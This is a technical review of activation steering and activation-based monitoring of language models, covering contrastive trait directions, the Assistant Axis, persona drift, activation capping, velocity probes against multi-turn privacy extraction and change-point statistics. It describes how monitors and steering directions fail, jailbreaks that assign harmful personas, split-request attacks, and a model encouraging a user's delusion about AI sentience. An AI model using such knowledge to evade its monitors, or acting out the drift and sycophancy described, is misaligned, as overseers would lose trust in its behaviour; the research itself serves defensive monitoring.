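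### From one pair of prompts to hundreds

In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which makes a direction from a single pair of prompts. They ran a model on two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens, and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. They then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activations while it processed a different prompt. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" direction changed the model's continuation of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. With a direction for weddings added at the best layer, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

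A single pair is a thin basis for a trait. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but they are also different words with different associations, and the subtraction keeps all of that. Panickssery and colleagues report that activation addition doesn't work consistently across behaviours or prompts. Their own method, contrastive activation addition, averages the differences from hundreds of pairs:

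$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a multiple-choice question, $y_i^+$ is the answer letter for the behaviour, $y_i^-$ is the letter for its opposite, and $a$ is the activation at the answer letter. Averaging the activations for each set separately and subtracting the averages gives the same vector, so the vector is also called a mean difference, and the examples don't strictly have to be paired.

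The question appears in both halves of a pair, so subtracting cancels most of its contribution. The remaining difference has a part that all the pairs share and a part specific to each pair, such as how one question interacts with its two answers. If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, the length of their average falls as one over the square root of the number of pairs, so 100 pairs reduce it to about a tenth. Averaging doesn't shrink the shared part, which includes anything that accompanies the trait in every pair. For example, if the sycophantic answer were always A, the average would still include the difference between A and B, however many pairs were used.

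In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) tested how many pairs are enough, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour. In most sets, the direction from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the direction from 500 pairs, and the direction from 150 pairs had one above 0.95. These figures slightly overstate the agreement because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs.

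### Projecting the delta

To compare a delta with $v$, one first scales $v$ to length 1, so that $\hat v = v / \|v\|$. The projection $p$ and the leftover part $r$ are then

$$p = \Delta \cdot \hat v, \qquad r = \Delta - p\,\hat v$$

The leftover $r$ is at a right angle to the trait direction, so $\|\Delta\|^2 = p^2 + \|r\|^2$, where $p$ is the projection of the delta $\Delta$ onto that direction. This projection equals the later state's projection minus the earlier state's. A monitor can therefore store one number per trait instead of whole activations, although it then can't compute the leftover.

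In the three-dimensional example, the delta was (1, 0, 2). Suppose two pairs of examples for flattery have differences of (3, 2, 4) and (3, −2, 4). The second coordinate reflects the topics of the two questions and cancels in the average, which is (3, 0, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the unit direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). The delta's projection on this direction was 2.2, so the part of the delta along it is 2.2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (1.32, 0, 1.76). Subtracting that part from the delta leaves (−0.32, 0, 0.24), which has length 0.4. About 97% of the delta's squared length (4.84 out of 5) therefore lies along the flattery direction.

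Another document might produce a delta of (1, 6, 2). The projection is again 2.2, but the leftover now has a length of about 6. A monitor that recorded only flattery would score the two documents the same, even though the second changed the state mostly in other ways. Real deltas probably resemble the second case, because a model's state has thousands of dimensions and a single direction spans only one. In 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 0.02 in size. The leftover may include a change in behaviour that nobody made a direction for, but it also includes the effects of position and vocabulary, so its length is hard to interpret.

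Trait directions can overlap, so adding more of them doesn't divide the delta neatly among traits. If the directions for flattery and friendliness have a cosine of 0.5, a movement entirely along friendliness also registers as a movement half as large along flattery.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, put readings of this kind beside a chat window, where people could follow six traits of Llama 3.1 8B as they talked to it. Their score for a trait is

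$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

where $a$ is the activation at the last token of the user's message. Dividing by the squared length expresses the result as a multiple of $v$ itself, so in the example above the flattery score rises by 2.2/5 = 0.44. In other words, the document moved the state 44% as far along the direction as the average gap between flattering and ordinary examples. The interface then rescales each trait to a common range.

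The researchers simulated 12-message conversations. They wrote each message to bring out one end of a trait and compared the score for that trait before and after the message. With an ordinary assistant, messages meant to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while messages meant to bring out its opposite lowered it by only 0.12. For sycophancy, the average rise was 0.06 and the average fall was 0.23. The scores moved in the intended direction, but by such different amounts that using a single threshold for all six traits would make little sense.

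In another test, the developer's instructions told the model how strongly to show each trait on a scale from 1 to 10, and the scores closely followed that number, with an R² of at least 0.90. So the scores reflect instructions about a trait, but this test didn't compare them with the model's replies. The same doubt applies to the user messages, because a message written to elicit empathy is likely to be emotional itself, and the state at its last token could reflect the message as much as the coming reply.

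A direction computed in one language may also fit another poorly. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) examined a direction for the assistant's usual character, similar to the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues. Directions computed in languages with plentiful training data had an average cosine similarity of 0.918 with the English direction, compared with 0.713 for languages with little training data.

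### Steering as a test of cause

Any two sets of examples have a mean difference in activations, whether or not the model's behaviour depends on it. Steering tests for this dependence by adding a multiple of the mean difference vector $v$ to the activations while the model writes, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, and checking whether the output changes. Since nothing else about the run is different, the added vector must have caused any change.

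Panickssery and colleagues did this for seven behaviours, with 50 new multiple-choice questions for each. In Llama 2 13B, adding the direction for corrigibility (willingness to be corrected or modified) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. The sycophancy direction barely worked on these questions. Adding it lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. Larger additions or subtractions made the model's free-form writing worse.

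A large enough push in any direction will disrupt a model, so steering experiments need a comparison. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compared its directions with 100 random ones of the same length and 10 made from irrelevant pairs of words. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) instead compared directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount, which prevents a direction from seeming more effective merely because it disturbs the model more.

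A successful test shows that a push along the direction, at a particular layer and strength, is enough to change the behaviour, but a document with a similar projection may not have the same effect. The rest of the document's delta could counteract the push, and the movement along the direction may be much smaller than in the experiment. Panickssery and colleagues also add their vector at every token after the prompt, whereas a monitor usually measures the delta at one token.

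### Why the best detector may not steer

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a direction that changes a behaviour is not necessarily the best one for detecting it, so a steering test is not enough to choose a direction for a monitor. The benchmark scores the same directions on both tasks. Wu, Arora and colleagues made directions for 500 concepts, using 144 example texts per concept, at two layers of Gemma 2 2B and two of Gemma 2 9B. They tested detection on new texts, including some that used a related word in a different sense. For steering, a language model rated the output from 0 to 2 for how well it expressed the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text.

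| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Direction trained for both roles | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting a model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good detectors, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high for steering. Neither steered nearly as well as asking the model to include the concept. The result for word counts is a reason to be cautious about the detection scores. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from automatically generated labels, which they say often describe particular words rather than abstract ideas. A method that detects such concepts with an AUC of 0.94 may not detect sycophancy or an intention to deceive as well.

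Sadeghi and Becker found a much larger gap in detection when they tested truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. The mean difference had AUCs of 0.60 to 0.89, and the best direction had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference ignores how much activations vary among examples of the same kind. A better detector gives less weight to the directions in which they vary most. Fisher's linear discriminant does this with

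$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1} v$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary, separately and together, within each set of examples.

In the flattery example, $v$ is (3, 0, 4). Suppose that among examples of the same kind the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the third a variance of 16, perhaps because the third also depends on the length of the text. The discriminant is then (3/1, 0, 4/16) = (3, 0, 0.25), which gives the third coordinate little weight. If the coordinates vary independently and follow bell curves, the discriminant has an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the mean difference. But the discriminant would be a strange direction for pushing the model towards flattery, because most of the difference between flattering and ordinary examples is in the third coordinate.

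With thousands of coordinates and fewer examples, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker therefore used $(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} v$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and varied $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the correction for the variation shrinks and the result approaches the direction of the mean difference. In each of the six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best detector was. When they repeated the test across layers, this held in 59 of 60 combinations.

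For truthfulness, the best detector shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did, but for sentiment it steered the model about as well. A monitor for deltas would presumably also need to estimate $\Sigma$ from the deltas of harmless documents, because variation among those deltas obscures its signal. These comparisons all used single states, so they don't show how large the benefit would be for deltas.

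A direction can also be very good at detecting something other than the behaviour. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 matching questions about real ones. They report an AUC of 1.000 for the mean difference between the two groups' activations. However, their methods section says they tested detection with a logistic regression on those activations, which would show only that some direction separates the groups perfectly. Adding the mean difference made the model refuse less often and invent more answers. A monitor using this direction could correctly detect that a document had introduced an unfamiliar name but wrongly predict whether the model would admit to not knowing it.

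The same study built another detector from the output weights for cautious and confident opening words. This detector also separated the two groups almost perfectly, but its cosine with the mean difference was only 0.11. The direction that did produce refusals was a weak detector. For a simpler behaviour, wrapping JSON (a data format) in formatting marks, a single direction distinguished clean JSON from wrapped JSON, and adding it removed the marks in every test. A direction made from the activations was still nearly at a right angle to it.

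Part of the explanation is that steering has to affect the output, while a detector only has to separate examples. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026), probes classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering at the early layers had no effect. The paper predicted steering success by applying the model's own output weights directly to an intermediate state and checking whether they already gave the right answer. Across 24 concepts, the rank correlation between this measure and the steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Billa tested single-token answers, such as replacing London with Paris, so the measure may be less useful for traits that show only over a whole reply.

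### When the examples don't agree on a direction

A direction that works on average can still fail on many questions. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested directions for the 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. They used 250 pairs to make each direction and 500 questions to test it. For about a third of the questions, adding the direction made the intended answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for the least reliable.

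Two measurements on the training examples predicted which directions would work. One was the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the average difference. The other was the distance between the two sets of examples along the direction, relative to their spread. For the least steerable behaviours, the differences from individual pairs were scattered, and some were at right angles to the average. Averaging produces a vector even when the examples have no common direction. Both checks take little compute, and a monitor's designer could run them before naming a direction.

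A more worrying problem for monitoring is that the same trait could have several quite different directions. Braun and colleagues recorded activations with seven prompt formats, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer. Directions from all seven formats steered the model about equally well on average, but directions made from the same questions with different formats had cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. If a delta lay entirely along one of two directions with a cosine of 0.07, its projection on the other would be only 7% of its length. Two monitors for the same trait could therefore give very different readings for the same document, and a steering test wouldn't show which was right.

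Testing on clean prompts can also make directions look more dependable than they are. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) requires a method to control the behaviour, preserve the model's other abilities and withstand changes to the prompt, all at one fixed strength. Its tests on four models found failures that clean prompts often hide.

### Predicting whether a suppressed behaviour returns

A more direct approach is to compare internal states with how often the behaviour occurs. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* for behaviours that training had taught a model and then partly hidden. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on bad advice about subjects such as medicine and finance. Training on such advice can make a model harmful on unrelated subjects too. Every training example began with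 the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." This technique, called inoculation prompting, ties the bad behaviour to the instruction, so the behaviour mostly disappears when the instruction is absent.

It can come back under other instructions. With no instruction, the 7-billion-parameter models gave harmful answers 1.2% of the time. The original instruction raised this to 48.1%, and requests for risky advice or unusual tips also increased it substantially. The researchers wanted to predict which of 18 instructions would revive the behaviour. They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and compared it with $\mu$, the average activation at that point across the training examples. For an instruction $t$, the score is

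$$s(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\, \mu\big)$$

where $Q$ is a set of questions and $h(q,t)$ is the activation when question $q$ follows instruction $t$. The activation depends on the question as well as the instruction, so a single comparison could be high or low merely because of the subject. Averaging over the same questions for every instruction reduces this effect, much as averaging over pairs does for a contrast direction. The researchers measured behaviour on separate questions, with 50 answers to each, so a coincidence in the wording of one set couldn't produce the correlation.

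They also ran a simpler version of the experiment, in which the models learned to write in capital letters. The rank correlations between each score and how often the behaviour returned were:

| Behaviour and model | Internal state | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Harmful answers, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

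Text similarity here is the cosine between the test instruction and the training instruction in a separate text-embedding model. Two test instructions show why it failed with capital letters. "Do not write in uppercase" is close in subject to the training instruction, "You always capitalize your responses", but has the opposite effect, while "Write like a royal herald" doesn't mention capitals. The internal state evidently reflected something about how the model would respond that the text comparison did not capture.

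The correlations may be somewhat inflated, because Kwon and colleagues chose the layer with the highest correlation for each behaviour and model. According to one figure caption, that search used held-out instructions, but the main text doesn't make the separation clear. They also didn't alter the activations to test whether the similarity causes the behaviour to return.

Their main score measures closeness to a reference state and doesn't subtract one state from another. A second version is closer to the activation delta because it compares the states under the test and training instructions on the same question. It gave similar results. Both versions predict how often an instruction revives the behaviour across many answers, which is easier than predicting a single reply. A monitor could use the same kind of averaging by adding several fixed questions after a document and recording the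 state after each one. This would require an extra pass, or part of one, for every question.

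## How does the internal state move over a conversation?

In a conversation, a monitor can read the model's internal state at every turn. It can then subtract each turn's state from the next one's, or subtract the first state from the latest. The better comparison depends on how the state moves. If small changes add up in one direction, the states at neighbouring turns look alike, and only the comparison with the first state shows how far the model has moved. If each message more or less resets the state, the distance from the first state mostly reflects the current subject.

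Much of the evidence concerns persona drift, a model's gradual departure from the character it is supposed to have. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier research on characters assigned in a prompt, which found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Lu and colleagues instead looked in the activations for drift from the default character, the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be.

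### A direction for the default character

They used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost, oracle and hive, and wrote five prompts for each. They asked the same 240 questions with every prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question was how the model views people who take credit for others' work. They also collected 1,200 answers to the same questions from the model as itself, with either no instructions or instructions to behave normally.

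A second language model judged how fully each answer played its role, and the researchers discarded the answers that didn't play it at all. They then averaged the middle-layer activations over all the tokens of the remaining answers. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default character minus the average for the roles:

$$v = \bar h_{\text{default}} - \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R} \bar h_r$$

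Here $R$ is the set of roles that the model played fully, without mentioning that it was an AI. A high projection on $v$ means the model is close to its default character. Because $v$ contrasts that character with hundreds of others, a low projection doesn't identify which of them the model resembles.

Subtracting two averages always produces some direction, but there is good evidence that the Assistant Axis is an important one in the models. The researchers also looked for the direction along which the role vectors varied most, without using the default character. At the middle layer, this direction had a cosine above 0.71 with the Assistant Axis in every model. The default character lay almost at the end of it, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role, but was somewhere in the middle on the other leading directions.

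Steering also had the expected effect. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the assistant end and told it to act as a debugger, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. Without steering, it gave its real name. Steering the models towards the assistant end made them less likely to comply with jailbreaks that assign a harmful character, which otherwise succeeded 65% to 89% of the time.

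The axis still accounts for only a small part of the variance in activations. In ordinary chat responses, all the directions that distinguish roles together accounted for 19% to 34% of it. Lu and colleagues suspect that much of the rest comes from the content and syntax of the response.

### Up to fifteen turns in four settings

Lu and colleagues followed the models over time by having Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play the user in four settings: coding, writing, therapy-like support and philosophical discussion of AI. Each setting had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns, and the model under study had no system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). The researchers averaged the activations of all the responses at each turn and projected the result onto the axis.

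In coding and writing conversations, the projections drifted slightly but stayed in the assistant's usual range. In therapy-like conversations and conversations about AI and self-awareness, they moved much farther from the assistant end. This happened in all three models and with all three simulated users.

The curves are averages, but a monitor has to judge one conversation at a time. A smooth average decline could come from many slow declines or from sudden drops at different turns. The later points also average fewer conversations, as few as ten, so they partly reflect which conversations lasted that long. The simulated users also didn't repeat themselves, and their messages may have become more emotional or philosophical as the conversation went on. That would lower the projections even in a model with no tendency to drift by itself.

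### The latest message predicts the position but not the change

For anyone who wants to subtract states, the most instructive result is that a user's message predicts where the next response will land on the axis much better than it predicts how far that is from the previous response. Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 of these messages into vectors with a separate text-embedding model and used regression to make both predictions. The R² (the share of the variation accounted for) was 0.53 to 0.77 for position but only about 0.10 for the change.

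Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest user message, rather than on the previous position. Requests for bounded tasks, technical explanations, edits and practical instructions kept the projection high. It fell when the user pressed the model to reflect on how it works, asked what its experiences were like, requested a particular authorial voice or disclosed something painful.

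The 0.10 could give the impression that changes between turns are mostly noise, but a low figure is what one would expect even if the message did nearly all the work. Suppose that the position at turn $t$ is a part set by the latest message, $f_t$, plus independent noise $e_t$. The change is then

$$p_t - p_{t-1} = (f_t - f_{t-1}) + (e_t - e_{t-1})$$

The latest message determines $f_t$, but the change also depends on the message before it and contains two lots of noise. If the message parts of neighbouring turns have a correlation of $\rho$, and the latest message predicts the position with $R^2_p$, the best it can do for the change is

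$$R^2_\Delta = \frac{(1-\rho)^2 R^2_p}{2(1-\rho R^2_p)}$$

If $R^2_p$ were 0.65, roughly the middle of the reported range, and consecutive messages were unrelated, $R^2_\Delta$ would be 0.33. But messages in a conversation usually stay on a subject, and a correlation of 0.55 between consecutive messages would lower $R^2_\Delta$ to 0.10. A regression that also used the previous message might predict the change much better.

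The change in internal state between neighbouring turns partly reflects the difference between the two user messages. If someone describes a bereavement and then asks for help with a spreadsheet, the projection will probably jump towards the assistant end of the axis, even though nothing has gone wrong or been corrected. To detect slow drift, it makes more sense to compare the latest position with the model's normal range than with the previous turn.

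The regression can't show how much the earlier conversation matters, because each message was a reply to what the model had just written. A cleaner experiment would send the same message after many different histories. One of the study's example conversations suggests that history has some effect. It began with a jailbreak that told Qwen to be an information broker who helps with insider trading, and the projections started far from the assistant end. They fell when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. The projections returned to the normal range only after several of these explanations. Qwen had consistently helped with the earlier unethical requests, but it then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs.

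Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found a similar pattern in models' outputs, without reading activations. At each turn they compared a model's probabilities for the next tokens with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. The gap fluctuated around a stable level for each model instead of growing without limit. Reminding the model of its goal lowered that level, from an estimated 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B.

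To estimate these levels, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line, $\Delta D_t = a + bD_t$, where $D_t$ is the gap at turn $t$ and $\Delta D_t$ is its change by the next turn. They interpret a negative $b$ as a restoring force that pulls the gap back towards $-a/b$. But $b$ could be negative without such a force. If each turn's gap were an independent draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one, and $b$ would be about −1. A negative slope is still evidence against errors simply accumulating, and it is consistent with a model that mostly responds to whatever came last.

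### Ordinary topics and users move the state too

If the latest message largely determines the internal state's position, harmless differences between conversations should also shift it. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* tested this with 2,940 simulated conversations on Gemma 2 27B, using simulated users with contrasting personalities, such as ironic or diplomatic. The study projected the model's activations onto the main directions along which personality traits vary.

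The model took on the manner of its users without being instructed to. The averages for opposite kinds of user were 3.4 to 6.4 standard deviations apart, and bell curves that far apart would barely overlap. When the study tested conversation topics one by one, the difference was statistically significant for 54% to 94% of them, depending on the trait direction. The shift also appeared in the model's writing, according to measurements of the text and a language model acting as judge.

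The category of topic also had a large effect, accounting for 53% to 64% of the variance in these personality directions when users were neutral. For instance, creative writing and politics lay at opposite ends of a direction from agreeable to antagonistic. A monitor with a single baseline for all conversations could easily raise an alarm just because a user switched from creative writing to politics. A separate baseline for each kind of topic would help, but the monitor would first have to identify the topic.

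"Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, because it suggests that the change is unwanted. When a model becomes ironic with an ironic user, its internal state has moved a long way along its personality directions, but the user may be happy with the result.

### Does a low projection predict harm?

Lu and colleagues tested this with two-turn conversations. The first turn assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked one of ten unrelated questions, which produced 2,750 openings. The second turn was a harmful request, such as how to run a ransomware attack. They tried 440 of these requests after every opening and recorded how often the model gave a harmful response.

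The farther the first response was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 across the models. The reading came before the harmful request, so this is a forecast, but it accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation between openings. Models told to be a demon were about as far from the default character as models told to be an angel, but their responses were more harmful.

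A high projection on the axis is therefore more informative than a low one. Responses near the assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones, which is fairly reassuring, at least for this sort of request. A low projection could mean that the model has taken on the character of an angel, a demon or a poet, and not all of these are harmful. A monitor could treat a low projection as a reason to look more closely, perhaps using directions for particular harmful traits.

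The researchers also used the axis to intervene. Activation capping sets a floor $\tau$ on the projection and changes an activation only when it falls below the floor:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(\langle h, v \rangle - \tau,\; 0)$$

Here $v$ has length 1 and $\langle h, v \rangle$ is the projection of $h$ onto it. Suppose the floor is 3. If the projection is 5, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the projection is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds $2v$ and raises the projection to 3. The part of the activation perpendicular to the axis stays the same. Ordinary steering, by contrast, adds its vector whether or not the model has drifted.

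Capping one layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of the 80 in Llama, all in the second half of the network. On 1,100 jailbreak prompts that assign the model a character, this cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of general ability. The researchers compared many combinations of floors and layers on these prompts and tests, so the effect on new prompts may be somewhat smaller.

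They also replayed long conversations with capping on. In one, a user became convinced they had discovered a theory of AI sentience. The uncapped Qwen told the user, "You're touching the edges of something real", and kept encouraging the belief even as the user mentioned worried relatives. The capped model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. The replay kept the user's messages the same, which makes the two versions easy to compare, but a real user would have reacted to the different answers.

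Capping compares the current projection with a fixed floor, so it doesn't need an activation delta. This approach makes sense if the current message matters more than the previous position.

### Activation velocity

Another approach is to learn from examples which movements between turns are dangerous. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) studies agents that hold private records and may share certain facts only with certain people. In its insurance scenario, the agent may tell an insurer about a patient's latest hospital visit but not the rest of the medical history. A dishonest insurer might try to extract the rest over many turns, using messages that each look harmless.

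Their activation velocity is the change in the state from one turn to the next, $v_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, where $a_t$ is the activation after the user's message at turn $t$. They train a linear probe to separate the velocities of dishonest conversations from those of honest ones. If $w$ is the probe's weight vector, the score after $t$ turns is the sum

$$C_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \langle v_k, w \rangle$$

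and the monitor stops the conversation when $C_t$ passes a threshold, before the agent replies.

The sum looks like a record of the whole conversation, but all the states in the middle cancel:

$$C_t = \langle (a_1 - a_0) + (a_2 - a_1) + \dots + (a_t - a_{t-1}),\; w \rangle = \langle a_t - a_0,\; w \rangle$$

Suppose the state's projections on $w$ over five readings are 0, 1, 3, 2 and 5. The changes are 1, 2, −1 and 3, which add up to 5. A conversation that jumped straight from 0 to 5 would get the same score. The cumulative score is therefore an ordinary delta between the first state and the latest, and it gives a slow approach no more weight than a sudden one. A sum that resets at zero, like those used in sequential alarms, would depend on the path. The velocities do affect training, since the probe learns $w$ from single steps.

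In the insurance scenario with Qwen 2.5 32B, the velocity probe detected every dishonest conversation. Llama Guard, Meta's text-based safety classifier, missed all of them, even with the privacy rule in its input. A set of language models that filtered all inputs and outputs let only 2.5% through, but it removed facts the agent needed, so honest users could no longer complete their tasks.

Das and Fioretto report a false-positive rate of 0.05% for the velocity probe, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the experiment. They had 80 conversations and trained on half of them, which leaves about 20 honest ones for testing, so a single false alarm would give a rate of 5%. The reported figure was probably meant to be the fraction 0.05, or 5%. False alarms were also rare at individual turns, peaking at 10% at the second turn for one of the three models.

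The study's single-turn probe reads one state, with no subtraction. In a comparison with other filters on individual prompts, run on the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, it missed no attacks and flagged no harmless requests. Das and Fioretto argue that such a probe doesn't carry over directly to conversations. But the single-turn and velocity results come from different attacks and different models, so we can't conclude from them that velocity is better. There is some reason to doubt that it is, because the velocity probe caught every attack in this scenario within the first three turns, when little drift can have built up. Many of these conversations may have been recognisable from a single state.

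The probe also caught attacks in styles it was not trained on, but more slowly. With the threshold chosen on the training conversations, it took up to seven turns to catch them all. With the threshold set at zero, so that any net movement in the dangerous direction raised an alarm, it took up to five turns for two of the three new styles. But this change also made one honest conversation with GPT-OSS 20B set off alarms for its first eight to ten turns instead of its first six.

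A harder test used attacks that split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and combine the answers afterwards. It included 450 attacks and 450 harmless conversations, on subjects from hate speech to legal advice. Accuracy passed 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. Averaged over turns, it was 87% to 89% for the three models with published averages. The lower accuracy makes sense, since a single direction had to cover many kinds of harm.

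The second privacy scenario allowed an agent to share the free slots in a calendar but not the rest of it. The directions for the two scenarios, taken from the single-turn probes, were almost at right angles at every layer. A general probe for harmful requests, trained on jailbreaks, never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance prompts. The Assistant Axis can flag many kinds of unusual behaviour but doesn't distinguish between them. A privacy probe is more specific, but a developer apparently has to train a new one for each rule.

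### Curvature across turns

Two displacements can also be compared with each other. Liang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Divergence*, read the state at the last token of each user message and compute what they call temporal curvature, the cosine between one displacement and the next:

$$\kappa_t = \frac{v_t \cdot v_{t-1}}{\|v_t\|\,\|v_{t-1}\|}$$

A curvature near 1 means the state kept moving in the same direction, and a curvature near −1 means it turned back. Unlike the cumulative velocity score, curvature depends on the path the state took. It doesn't require a trained direction, but it does require three readings, so it can't be computed until the third message.

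The tests used maths and coding problems revealed piece by piece, and simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. The models were Qwen3 14B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all six combinations of task and model, failed runs had a lower average curvature than successful ones. The gaps were 0.03 to 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is small for judging a single run.

Most of the median curvatures were negative. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of updates that reverse the previous turn's direction, but noise would also produce it. The state at the middle turn is the end of one displacement and the start of the next, so if that state is unusual, the first displacement points towards it and the second points away. The cosine between the two displacements is about −0.5 when the states are independent draws around a fixed average, and about 0 when the steps are independent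 of each other, as in a random walk. We would therefore expect a mildly negative value if each new message partly resets the state.

Their second measure tracks whether the states spread out during a run. After each turn they compute the variance of all the states so far, then fit a line to this series. The slope was higher in successful runs for all six combinations, though not significantly for the airline tasks. They take this to mean that the model stops exploring too early in failing runs.

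Run length could distort both measures, because failed runs are usually longer, with more retries and dead ends. Liang and colleagues take one reading per turn and compare runs at the same turn number, which removes some of this distortion. But their main comparison of curvature averages over whole runs, so longer runs include later turns that shorter ones don't have.

The difference in internal states between failed and successful runs also depends on what the agent was doing. In the airline tasks, the difference was clearest when the agent replied to the user three times in a row, and there was hardly any during sequences of database lookups. Three replies in a row made up 23.6% of three-turn sequences in failed runs and 9.1% in successful ones. Repeated replies can mean that the agent and the user are making no progress, which one could also notice by counting the agent's actions.

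The researchers then used the measures to decide when a model should switch on its thinking mode, in which it reasons at length before it acts. All the policies in the next table except the first also used this mode for the first two turns. The figures are averages over the airline and shop tasks with the two Qwen models:

| When the model thinks | Tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
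| Never | 24.1% | 104,800 |
| First two turns only | 34.9% | 99,500 |
| Always | 35.3% | 104,100 |
| When curvature is low | 39.4% | 91,900 |
| When the variance slope is high | 38.1% | 94,800 |

Liang and colleagues report a rise from 24.1% to 39.6%, which matches taking the better of the two triggers in each setting. More than two thirds of the gain came from thinking on the first two turns, before curvature is available. The trigger was still useful, adding 4.5 percentage points and using fewer tokens. The best curvature threshold ranged from −0.10 to −0.20 across settings, so a new task would need its own threshold. For Qwen3 14B on the shop tasks, a much simpler rule, to think whenever the next action was likely to be a database lookup, did almost as well as curvature (39.3% against 39.7%).

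The variance trigger switches on thinking when the slope is high, even though failed runs had lower slopes. The model still completed more tasks with this trigger. Unless the published sign is a mistake, extra thinking at those turns must help for some reason other than rescuing runs that were about to fail.

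## When does a run of noisy scores amount to a real change?

A monitor that reads the internal state at every turn or token produces a series of scores, and any one of them can be high by chance. A threshold high enough to exclude these chance results will also miss a small, lasting shift. Change-point detection, a branch of statistics, addresses this problem by combining evidence from several scores.

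In the basic setup, the scores come from one distribution, $f_0$, until some unknown time and from another, $f_1$, afterwards. After each score, the test checks whether the switch has happened. It can raise a false alarm or detect the change late, and lowering the alarm threshold shortens the delay but makes false alarms more likely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou et al., 2021) gives an example in which the average score rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, the test detected the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it gave a false alarm at observation 112.

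The usual measure of false alarms is the mean number of observations before one occurs if nothing ever changes. *Changepoint detection for dependent Gaussian sequences* (2013) points out that this average doesn't limit how much false alarms cluster. If people review each alarm, a burst of them could be worse than the same number spread evenly.

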